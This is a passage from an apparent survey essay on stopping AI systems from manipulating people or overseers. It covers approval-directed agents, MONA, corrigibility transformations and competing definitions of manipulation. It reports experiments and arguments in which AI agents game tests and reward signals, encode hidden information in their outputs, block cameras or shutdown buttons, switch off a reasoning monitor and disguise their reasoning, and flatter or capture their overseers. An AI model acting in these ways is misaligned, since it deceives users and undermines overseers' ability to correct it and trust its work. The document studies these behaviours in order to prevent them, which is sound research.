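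*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a broader version of this restriction, also to prevent deception. Its AI should have no incentive to act through other agents, including its own future self. One objection is that an AI that assumes it cannot influence its own later choices cannot carry out a multi-step plan. The proposal suggests using such an AI to simulate careful human reasoning. But a simulation of people presumably contains agents, and the AI would assume that it could not affect them either.

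An AI that ignores its influence on what people choose can still control what they get in other ways. In the example with options A and B, an AI that wants to sell B and believes it cannot change people's choices can switch the labels. Then 73% of those who prefer A get B, the same share as with the badge, though none of them has changed their mind.

### Overseers and forecasts

Two papers from 2026 address related problems for more capable systems. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an AI that really aims at human welfare but regards its goal as settled and sees nothing to learn from being overruled. Such an AI would have no reason to harm humanity, but it could still gain by ensuring that nobody ever used their power to stop it. If total welfare is the sum of each person's welfare, manipulating the few people who hold that power would barely lower the total. With 100 overseers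 in a population of 8 billion, even destroying all the overseers' welfare would lower it by only one part in 80 million.

Treating the overseers' attitudes as delicate would remove this incentive, but it would also remove any incentive to earn their trust by doing good work. The test for control incentives cannot distinguish earned trust from capture, because both run from the AI's action through the overseer to the AI's goal. They differ in how the AI wins the overseer over. A path-specific objective could in principle allow influence through good evidence and block influence through flattery, but only if the designers could draw a diagram with separate arrows for the two.

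Clark's argument does not apply to an AI that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, because it has its own reason to keep their judgement intact, as in the off-switch game.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) instead describes an AI that may forecast every effect of its own answers, including effects on people, but training never rewards it for any of them. The AI learns from a fixed dataset, and what happens after it answers does not affect that round of training.

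A forecast can bring about what it predicts. Suppose a bank fails 95% of the time if the AI publishes a forecast of 95%, and 20% of the time if it publishes 20%. Either forecast would be correct. An AI rewarded in training for the accuracy of its published forecasts would favour 95%, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues have the AI estimate what would follow from publishing each forecast. Separate program code then chooses which one to publish, using explicit criteria that people can audit.

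They define this disinterest with a symmetry. Training is "consequence-invariant" if swapping two futures that share the same past and looked equally likely beforehand does not change how the training treats a predictor. Rewarding a predictor for bringing about one of the two futures would break the symmetry. They admit that the condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

Bengio and colleagues also bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. The chance is at most R · C, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training can multiply this by 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers should be small but do not measure either, and they describe requirements for the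 system but do not build one.

Unlike a path-specific AI, this predictor does not have to assume that people won't react. In the example of the driver and the bridge, it could correctly predict that a warning would prevent the accident. But it has no reason of its own to give the warning, and it could predict just as accurately which lie would work best. Bengio and colleagues' guarantees do not cover an agent built around the predictor, so its designers would still have to decide which human reactions the agent may try to cause.

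## Optimizing only for present approval

A path-specific objective depends on an assumption about how a person would otherwise have developed. Designers can avoid that assumption by limiting how far ahead the AI looks. The AI is allowed to predict whether a person approves of an action now, but not to choose the action for its effect on what the person later does, believes or approves of.

### Choosing the action a person would rate highest

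Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, an essay published on Arbital, is the best-known proposal of this kind. In it, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly an overseer called Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

An ordinary chess program looks for moves that win, whereas Arthur looks for moves that Hugh would think are good. Arthur's play is therefore limited by Hugh's judgement as well as its own ability. Christiano replies that the ratings are hypothetical, so Arthur can estimate what Hugh would say about each of billions of small decisions if he had hours to think, assistants and powerful computers. Hugh could also use one such AI to help him oversee a stronger one. Christiano expects errors to do less damage in this design than in an AI that pursues a goal, because careless ratings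 lead Arthur to work carelessly, while an AI pursuing a wrong goal has reason to hide the mistake.

Hugh's ratings still have to reflect how much better one action is than another. Suppose Arthur can cross a bridge or wait, and he thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.995 to waiting, Arthur waits.

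In the more formal version of the rule in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the AI takes the action the operator would consider best "upon reflection". It adds that a full definition must also specify the operator and what counts as reflection.

### Approval before and after the results

The timing of the rating matters a great deal. Suppose Arthur can either do a useful job or flatter Hugh. Beforehand, Hugh would rate the job 0.7 and the flattery 0.4. But flattery puts him in such a good mood that he would rate it 0.9 afterwards. An AI that maximizes the rating Hugh would give beforehand does the job, but one that maximizes the rating it will receive afterwards flatters him.

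Christiano also describes a version in which Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters later. He argues that Arthur would not try to manipulate these ratings, because it only predicts them. But he adds that the predictions depend on what Arthur expects itself to do. If it expects to do the job, it predicts that Hugh will be in his usual mood and would rate flattery 0.4, so it does the job. If it expects to flatter Hugh, it predicts a rating of 0.9 for flattery, so it flatters him. Each expectation confirms itself, so Arthur has no reason to switch from either one to the other.

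### The dispute over unconstrained effects

Critics of the proposal argue that high approval now leaves many effects on the person undetermined. Someone told to keep an infant alive in the wilderness without optimizing for any other effect on the child would get little guidance from that instruction, because every way of doing it would shape the child somehow. Defenders answer that the rule "choose the action with the highest expected rating" leaves the AI nothing to decide, so although the action will have other effects, the AI did not choose it to produce them.

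An example from Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, makes it possible to test both claims. An ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which photos go on top. Suppose the valet is an AI, the grandnephews are Tom and Sam, and the AI has three options:

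| Selection | Rating at a glance | Rating if he knew how the AI chose | Tom's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A representative sample | 0.80 | 0.90 | 50% |
| The most touching photos, mostly of Tom | 0.85 | 0.60 | 65% |
| Tom at his best and Sam at his worst | 0.70 | 0.10 | 85% |

An AI that maximizes the rating at a glance picks the touching photos. The defenders are right that it isn't optimizing for a change to the will. An AI optimizing for Tom's inheritance would pick the last selection, which helps Tom most, and this one would have favoured Sam if Sam's photos had been more touching. But Sam still loses 15% of the estate to an effect nobody chose, so the critics are right that the lack of intent does not protect Sam.

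The considered rating protects the billionaire only if the AI can predict a judgement he never makes, based on facts he doesn't have. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much the imagined overseer knows.

In the discussion under Armstrong's post, Christiano proposed that users ask the AI what it is trying to achieve, and object if the answer is "to get you to believe X". An AI that wanted to hide such an aim would have to keep up an elaborate set of lies, which is a much more blatant failure. Armstrong answered that true statements can mislead too, since the valet could honestly say it was helping the billionaire write his will. Asking about aims would also not expose a problem with the AI that chose the touching photos, because that AI has no hidden aim. In that case, it would work better to follow Rohin Shah's suggestion and have the AI describe the ways it might persuade the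 billionaire and ask which he would endorse.

Another participant, Wei Dai, asked which version of the user the AI should answer to. After an evening with photos of Tom, the billionaire may prefer photos of Tom next time. If the AI answers to him as he is now, small errors could accumulate into a large change in his values, with nothing to correct it. Christiano agreed that the AI should answer to the current user and that this leaves drift unsolved, but he considered drift less urgent than getting an AI to try to help in the way people want. That order of priorities is reasonable, but the user's approval of each step doesn't guarantee where a long series of steps will lead.

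### How an outer loop restores the incentive

The process around a training algorithm may favor planning even when the algorithm counts only the present reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
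|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the present round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A short-sighted agent should still defect, because defecting gives it 0.5 more in the present round whatever it did before. Cooperation stands for any action that gives up some reward now for more later, such as changing a user's tastes to make them easier to predict.

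Agents trained only with a short-sighted algorithm almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added the same outer loop as in their simulated website, which regularly replaces the worst agents with copies of the best. Agents that happened to cooperate scored higher, so the loop copied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though nobody had changed the reward or told the agents to look ahead.

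This happened even when the outer loop compared agents after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it is usually collecting the benefit of that earlier cooperation. The same correlation can mislead a short-sighted learner without any outer loop. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

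Their remedy, context swapping, moves agents between copies of the environment so that each one's investment benefits the next. It removed most of the cooperation, though up to 20% remained in some small populations. It did not work well on the simulated website, where the outer loop made recommenders more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, so a developer testing a weak system could have missed it.

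A company could create a similar loop without meaning to. It might train each version of an assistant only on immediate approval, then keep whichever version has the most returning users after a month.

### Far-sighted approval for a short-sighted learner

*MONA* turns present approval into a training method for AI systems that act over several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favours the action with the highest

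immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer can look far ahead, but training gives the AI no credit for what actually happens afterwards. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn a high reward for something the designers would not want.

Its developers at Google DeepMind compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a small grid world.

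| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Trivial tests and code that passes only those | More varied tests and better code |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries whose tone gives away the nationality | Neutral summaries and decisions that ignore nationality |
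| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes | Pushing in one box |

One programming problem was to sort a list. The model from ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned a higher training reward than the MONA model but scored lower on good tests that it had not written.

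In the loan task, the correct answer always matched the applicant's nationality and matched their cash flow 70% of the time. Each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. MONA averaged about 0.4. Ordinary training scored higher, even though a monitor read every summary and penalized any mention of nationality. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier step.

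The protection depends on the overseer approving plans because they seem good beforehand. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made from it. The model again learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, because this led to better-scoring decisions. If the overseer always waits for the final result and rewards that, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

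### What MONA costs

The paper proves that MONA can do at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how well that expert would do from each point onwards. But MONA gives up strategies that the overseer cannot recognize as good. The paper's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which top players at first thought was a blunder. MONA's developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 because of this limitation and because the risks were still limited.

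Approval can also be hard to supply. In the camera task, the researchers calculated it from a policy that already solved the problem in the intended way. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this calculated approval with a model trained to predict whether behaviour was intended.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
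| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original project's published data. The last row comes from a pilot with 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the AI may have needed more training. The zero in that row is weak evidence of safety, because an AI that rarely completes the task has had little chance to learn to cheat at it.

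### Rewarding an AI as if it could refuse correction

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses one-step rewards for a narrower purpose, to stop an AI from resisting changes to its goal. The method takes almost any goal and builds a new one from it:

1. With every action, the AI can accept or refuse any update (including a shutdown) that people send through an approved channel. Refusing costs nothing.
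2. The AI predicts the long-run value Q of each action under its original goal, assuming that it refuses updates.
3. Its new reward is that prediction, plus a small bonus δ if it chooses to accept updates. It receives this reward as soon as it chooses, and later rewards count for nothing.

reward(action, choice) = Q(action, refuse) + δ · [choice is "accept"]

Suppose a robot's direct route to its target crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request 90% of the time. The robot can first detour to press a button that blocks these requests. Reaching the target is worth 10 by the direct route and 8 after the detour, and δ is 1.

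| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct, accept shutdown | 1 | 11 |
| Press the button, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button, accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

The original goal favours refusing to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, the robot presses the button instead. Under the new goal, pressing the button wastes time, because the reward is already calculated as if no update will interfere. The robot takes the direct route and accepts shutdown, however small the bonus is.

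Hudson tested this in a similar grid world, training each kind of agent 64 times. With one approved shutdown tile active, agents with the new goal accepted shutdown in 92% of runs, about as often as the tile produced a shutdown request. Ordinary agents accepted it in 8% of runs, and a large reward for shutting down raised this only to 9%. Agents that could not refuse pressed the button in 80% of runs.

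In a second grid world, agents collected fruit, and picking certain fruit triggered an update to their goal. Agents that could not refuse the update learned to avoid that fruit, while agents with the new goal picked it and nearly always accepted the update.

The third experiment gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat, and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it noticed the cheating. When they could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% with the new one. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The first result is weak evidence about incentives, because the prompt for the new goal told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling" it. The fall in disguised reasoning is stronger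 evidence, though almost all the disguising came from one model, Kimi-K2.5.

The proof that the new goal costs no performance before an update arrives makes several assumptions:

- The original goal must not value its own survival.
- The world must respond to an action in the same way whichever goal the AI has. People may break this assumption by treating an AI differently once they know it accepts correction.
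- Someone must designate the approved channels, and the AI must really be able to refuse updates for free.
- Interfering with those channels must cost the AI at least a little, or it would have no reason to leave them alone.

The method removes only one of the AI's motives for steering people, which is to stop them from sending an update. Q includes everything the AI expects to gain later under its original goal, so if that goal is to sell a product, a plan that slowly changes what customers want still scores well. With MONA, such a plan would also have to look good to the overseer at each step.

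### An action that wins its own approval

An AI that considers only the present step can still steer a person within that step. When it writes to someone, the message is the action they are judging and may also change how they judge it. Suppose a person would rate plan A at 0.7 and plan B at 0.5 after reading plain descriptions, but would rate A at 0.75 and B at 0.8 after reading persuasive ones. An AI that maximizes present approval would propose B with a persuasive description, without considering anything the person will do later. A recommender that looks one step ahead shows clickbait for the same reason.

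*MONA* acknowledges this limit. It shows that the AI still has an incentive to influence whoever supplies the approval, for instance by making them expect a good result, and it gives sycophancy as an example of a problem the method cannot solve. Smaller steps leave less room for persuasion in each message, but someone can approve of every message in a conversation that, taken as a whole, misleads them.

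Christiano's best answer is to apply approval to the AI's internal decisions too. Hugh might approve of a persuasive message after reading it, but he would not approve of a search for whatever wording would win him over. An AI that chose each step of its thinking by his approval would therefore never begin that search. This requires Hugh's approval, whether actual or well predicted, to reflect an understanding of what each step is for. The AI could explain its steps to him, but the explanations could also win his approval through persuasive wording. *MONA* allows an AI to explain why an action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, and warns that this can make reward hacking within a single step more likely.

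## Whether advice can be told apart from manipulation

When an AI chooses its words for their effect on someone, it may be advising them well or manipulating them. Most of the restrictions discussed so far work only if designers can tell which. Designers who set a path-specific objective must decide which effects on people the AI should ignore, and those who rely on present approval need overseers who notice when an explanation becomes manipulative. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can define the difference precisely enough to build it into an AI.

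### Steering a judge with nothing but the truth

The simplest rule, forbidding an AI to say anything false, would not prevent all manipulation, because true statements can also steer people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that selective truth can persuade even a perfectly rational listener. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both initially put that probability at 30%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but the judge knows the method, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the outcome in full.

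Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and a fraction x of innocent ones. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a test incriminates all of them along with a fraction x of the innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then at least 50% likely to be guilty as long as x is no more than 3/7. With x = 3/7, the test incriminates the 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60.

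No other truthful investigation gets more convictions. By Bayes' rule, the judge's probabilities of guilt after the investigation must average 30% across the possible results. If the judge convicts a share p of defendants, each at least 50% likely to be guilty, that average is at least 0.5p, so p cannot exceed 60%.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
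|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The investigation does not increase the number of verdicts the judge gets right, even though every report was true and the judge knew how the prosecutor had obtained it. An AI that decides which tests to run or which sources to read is in the prosecutor's position whenever it has a stake in the answer.

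The prosecutor needs a good model of the judge. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, the prosecutor can raise the chance of conviction to at most 0.3/t, or 40% if t is 75%. Robertson studies a version in which the judge is especially averse to wrongful convictions. The prosecutor can still benefit even if this aversion is extreme, but only without underestimating it. Underestimating the judge's threshold is a problem even in the simple version. The best test for a 50% threshold raises the judge's estimate to exactly 50% when it points to guilt, so a judge who requires 51% acquits everyone.

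Rough data can be enough, though. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the court convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, the share of defendants who are guilty could be anywhere from 20% (if those convicted are only 50% likely to be guilty and everyone acquitted is innocent) to about 70% (if everyone convicted is guilty and those acquitted are almost 50% likely to be). A test that incriminates every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones would persuade the court to convict those it incriminates anywhere in that range. If 30% of defendants are guilty, the court would convict 47.5% of them all.

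### Explanation and manipulation use the same methods

Armstrong argues that nobody can separate manipulation from explanation without drawing on human values. An expert explaining something to a beginner simplifies it, leaves out details (some of them arguably relevant), and stresses whatever will help the beginner understand. A skilled manipulator does the same. Even an AI that tells the whole truth has to choose what order to present it in.

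The obvious difference between explanation and manipulation is that a good explanation leaves people understanding more. Armstrong objects that understanding is hard to measure, and that an AI rewarded for producing it is still trying to put people in a particular state of mind. One critic replies that teachers have the same aim and seem able to check whether they have succeeded. Armstrong answers that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that anyone who judges between them and the schools is relying on values.

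More accurate beliefs can also lead to worse decisions, as another participant in that discussion showed. Suppose someone believes that option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 2, when they are really worth 1/2 and 2/3. They overestimate both but correctly choose B. If an AI reveals only the true value of B, they switch to A and lose 1/6. One belief has become more accurate and the other hasn't changed, but an AI that did this on purpose would arguably be manipulating them.

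Armstrong sees two ways to reduce manipulation. Designers could ban particular manipulative practices, which should work best on AIs of limited ability. They could also give an AI values closer to people's, so that it has less reason to manipulate them. Both approaches require some knowledge of human values, but not a complete account.

### Byrnes's case against an exact definition

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that manipulation has an exact definition useful for building safe AI. Byrnes works on designs for AGI with motives loosely based on human social ones. Such an AI would want people to feel good and would also want to respect their norms. He fears that it might gradually shift those norms until people welcomed a future devoted to pure pleasure. If someone could state a reliable rule against manipulation,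 it would prevent this.

According to Byrnes, people intuitively trace each action back to whoever freely willed it, as if free will had no causes. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the action seems to come from Bob's will, not Ahmed's. But biology and circumstances shape even a person's deepest desires, so no one's will is free of influence. The better an AI can model someone, the less useful this intuition is to it, because it can predict how anything it might say would change their desires. If Byrnes is right, improving the human model makes a ban on manipulation both more necessary and harder for the AI to interpret.

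People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes points out that a well-known self-help book is titled *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, not "Manipulate People". An AI that has its own goal and wants not to manipulate anyone could likewise steer people towards that goal and class this as helpful advice.

Designers could try to avoid the problem by making the AI indifferent to what people conclude. Byrnes sees a lot of merit in this but rejects it, because the most important use of AGI may be to discover surprising truths and help people understand them. That requires something like a good teacher, who notices where students are confused and looks for a clearer explanation. Such a teacher is optimizing to change people's beliefs, which often changes their desires too. In Sahbane and colleagues' guessing game, the signaller learned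 to communicate nothing, which gives some support to this argument.

The part about free will is less convincing. One commenter described deception without mentioning free will, as an AI saying false or partly true things that predictably mislead someone, who then acts in a way that serves the AI's preferences. Byrnes replied that he discussed free will to raise the possibility that no exact definition exists, and that his main argument is the review of candidate definitions that follows. The commenter's description also doesn't cover the prosecutor, who never misleads the judge about the odds.

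Another commenter proposed that advice benefits the listener, while manipulation benefits the speaker at the listener's expense. Whether the judge loses anything from the prosecutor's test depends on what the test is compared with. The judge reaches as many correct verdicts with it as with no investigation, but 30 fewer per 100 than with a full one.

A third argued that an exact definition probably exists, even if nobody knows it yet, because a general intelligence divides problems into subproblems and would not work if the part handling one subproblem kept overwriting the goals of the others. It must therefore have some way to prevent its parts from manipulating each other. Byrnes doubted that human minds have such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater before going out, for example, keeps the evening in mind throughout, and so does not ruin the sweater with too much heat. Neither account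 gives designers a definition they could use.

### Influence that is hidden and intended

Researchers most often define manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective the user doesn't know about. Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper divides manipulation into four components.

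| Component | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing the person increase the system's reward in training? | A system may ignore an incentive, or manipulate by chance without one |
| Intent | Does the system plan around how its behaviour will affect some objective? | Its plans and objectives may be hard to find inside the network |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | It is unclear how much they need to be aware of |
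| Harm | Would the person have been better off without the influence? | Someone has to choose a baseline and decide what counts as better off |

Designers can partly test for intent from the outside by changing how people respond to the system and checking whether it adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence. If a shopping assistant switches to a countdown timer as soon as people stop responding to "recommended" badges, it is probably using both to influence them.

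Covertness is harder to determine. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But someone can know that an algorithm picks their news without knowing how it picks or was trained. Asking people whether a system has changed them may also prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

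Some researchers avoid these questions by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would rule out a maths tutor that chooses exercises to improve what students know, even though students can meaningfully agree to this. If manipulation must also be covert, a tutor that works openly is not manipulating anyone. Defined this way, as hidden and intentional influence, manipulation is easier to state and accept than under many other definitions, but the prosecutor would not count as manipulative either, having hidden nothing.

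*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measures manipulation by how far people's beliefs move, and uses that measure to test an interface that tells users about manipulative tactics. The measure makes sense when researchers have given the AI a hidden aim and know which change in belief to look for. It would not work as a general test, because revealing the truth can move beliefs further than manipulation does. The prosecutor's investigation moves the judge's probability of guilt by 24 percentage points on average, while one that reveals the truth moves it by 42.

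### What the person would have wanted anyway

In 2024, Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, proposed penalizing an AI for any difference between the values a person ends up with and those they would have had if the AI had done nothing. Harms offered this only as a stopgap, because the penalty would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that the problem is worse, since plain facts can also change what a person wants.

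Harms replied that the penalty should apply to changes in people's terminal values, meaning what they want for its own sake, and not to changes in their plans. The AI may say that a shop has closed, which changes a plan to go there, but it should not tell harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs to make someone care more about pigs. Harms gave the example of a driver heading home who hears that an accident has closed the road and takes a detour. The news changes the route but not the wish to get home. Byrnes then conceded that the original objection might have been overstated.

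The distinction is useful, but an AI may not be able to tell from people's behaviour which kind of change it has caused. Suppose someone buys pork as long as their enjoyment, worth 5, exceeds w·s, where s is how much they think pigs suffer and w is how much they care. If w is 0.3 and s is 10, the product is 3 and they buy it. If they learn that pigs suffer twice as much as they thought, s rises to 20, the product rises to 6, and they stop. Harms's rule allows this because w has not changed. It forbids telling them a harrowing story that instead doubles w to 0.6, which also raises the product to 6. They stop buying pork in both cases, so their purchases don't show which number changed. The AI could ask how much they think pigs suffer, but a vivid and accurate account might well change both w and s.

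The rule would let an AI do most everyday work, including giving directions or medical facts, but little counselling or moral discussion. It could also discourage the AI from protecting people. If, in the AI's absence, an advertiser would have changed someone's values, the baseline includes that change, so preventing it counts as a departure. The rule may also be hard to build, because the methods Byrnes is developing can give an AI only certain kinds of goals, such as simple, concrete ones, and the line between values and plans is too abstract. Byrnes takes no position on whether a language model could learn it.

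### What the person would conclude on reflection

The baseline could instead be what the person would decide with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Pushing them towards that decision would be advice, and pushing them away from it would be manipulation. This would permit teaching, moral argument and protection from other people's tricks.

Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but has several doubts. A person given unlimited time to reflect might go mad. Many people might not reach true beliefs by reflecting, and an AI loyal to their eventual conclusions might resist correction from them today. One commenter adds that people have contradictory desires, which may not settle into a single set of conclusions. Nobody knows how to compute what a person would eventually conclude, and Byrnes has no idea what training would directly give an AI this aim.

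A different test proposed in the comments depends only on whether people trust the process that will change their minds. It uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that if you learn you will later consider something 80% likely, you should consider it 80% likely now. People rightly make exceptions when they expect to be drunk, forgetful or tricked into doubting their own memory. The commenter calls a change legitimate if the principle holds for it. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they do not regard that change as legitimate.

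This suggests letting people revise their opinions slowly, by methods they trust, and training a faster AI to predict where they end up. Nobody would need to know the right answers in advance. The commenter admits, however, that what makes a change legitimate is probably as complicated as human values themselves. The prosecutor's influence on the judge also satisfies van Fraassen's principle, because before the investigation the judge would agree that 50% is the right probability to hold after an incriminating result. The judge might still reject the choice of investigation, but the principle does not cover that.

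### What people want to happen to their wants

Another approach is to ask people how they would like to be influenced. Preferences about one's own preferences are called meta-preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and have its recommender take the answer into account. The company could also ask users afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that platforms have a financial interest in ignoring some answers, and that acting on others might be unethical.

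Kanwal and Tran treat their limits on how an AI may change a person as meta-preferences. Besides the limits on inner conflict and later regret, they propose three more. The AI should not make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. It should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. And it should keep its influence within bounds, which they define as

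Δ(t) = distance between the person's expected preferences at time t under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy

Δ(t) must stay below a fixed limit at every step, and its total over all steps must stay within a budget. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an educational AI, it could be what a human tutor would do, which would allow ordinary teaching.

Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each step to control how fast a person changes. As written, it controls how far the person is from the baseline, however slowly they got there. The budget also counts the same change again at every step. If a student becomes 0.1 units fonder of maths than the baseline predicts and stays that way, a budget of 1 runs out after ten steps.

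Comparing averages also leaves a loophole. Suppose a person would stay politically neutral, at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an AI tosses a coin to decide which extreme to push them to. Their expected position is still 0, so the measured influence is zero. Armstrong and colleagues' "unriggable" learning processes have a similar weakness because they also constrain only an average.

The constraint on beliefs would not stop the prosecutor, because it only requires that the judge's error does not increase. One of the error measures that Kanwal and Tran suggest is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the truth. By this measure, the judge's error falls from 0.21 before the investigation to 0.15 after the prosecutor's test, though a full investigation would have cut it to zero.

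These flaws all look repairable: a designer could, for example, compare whole distributions instead of averages, or require the most informative investigation available. The larger difficulty is that Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the distances, limits and baselines. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change. Their framework usefully makes these decisions explicit, but someone still has to decide which changes are improvements.

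### Averaging over possible future selves

An appendix to the Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sketches a way to avoid manipulation that does not require anyone to recognize it. The report is about getting an AI to reveal facts it knows and people cannot see, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera. Christiano, Cotra and Xu expect that the methods they explore for this could not also identify subtle manipulation, so they look for another way to avoid it.

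One proposal assumes that subtle manipulation is rare unless someone selects for it. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible shows you a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, you decide to devote your life to making paperclips, and you can find no flaw in how you reached that decision. But you could have seen many other advertisements that looked just as harmless beforehand. If 999 out of 1,000 of the resulting futures contain a version of you who rates a world full of paperclips at 0 out of 10, and one contains a version who rates it at 10, the average rating is 0.01. An AI guided by that average would not show you the advertisement.

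Unlike Carroll and colleagues' rule of unanimity, which lets any reachable version of Bob veto an action, this approach gives almost no weight to a version that only a carefully chosen message could produce. Christiano and colleagues also want the people who judge a future to be separate from the people living in it, so that an AI cannot improve its rating by making the inhabitants easy to please.

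A commenter on Byrnes's essay worked through a less extreme case, in which an AI can give someone experiences that change how much they care about cats compared with dogs. Each experience has less effect than the one before. If the available experiences push equally in both directions, the average person ends up where they started, so the AI gains nothing by choosing the order. But if one powerful experience moves people one unit towards cats and nothing moves them back, the overall shift depends on how much weight the designers give to futures that include it. If they weight futures with and without it equally, the shift is half a unit towards cats.

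Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad without obvious symptoms. Sane people would then be the exception among the possible futures, so the average would favour the conclusions of the mad. They propose a presumption in favour of conditions similar to those humans are adapted to, rather than whatever would happen by default, because the default may include manipulation by others.

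A sound moral argument might be as rare as an effective manipulation. In the commenter's version, every future self can ask an honest AI factual questions, so averaging their views would not lose rare facts. But it could still override the views of the few selves who had encountered an unusual but sound argument about what matters.

Computing the average looks out of reach for now. The AI would have to predict years of someone's life under many alternatives, including those open to a hostile AI. Christiano and colleagues call the sketch their best current guess and say that formalizing it raises a great many complications. The commenter expects it to give terrible results at extreme levels of intelligence, but thinks it could still work in practice if people handed over to a properly aligned AI before AI reached those levels.

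### Leaving the line to human judgement

Several replies to Byrnes question whether designers need an exact definition. One accepts that no sharp line exists but says that people can draw an adequate one case by case. Users would tell an AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation, and to ask about borderline cases. If the AI liked pink ponies, for example, it would have to admit that it planned to make futures with ponies sound attractive, and the user could forbid this. If an honest AI persuaded someone to want ponies after giving them several chances to object, that person would probably be happy with that future, even if it was not the best one possible.

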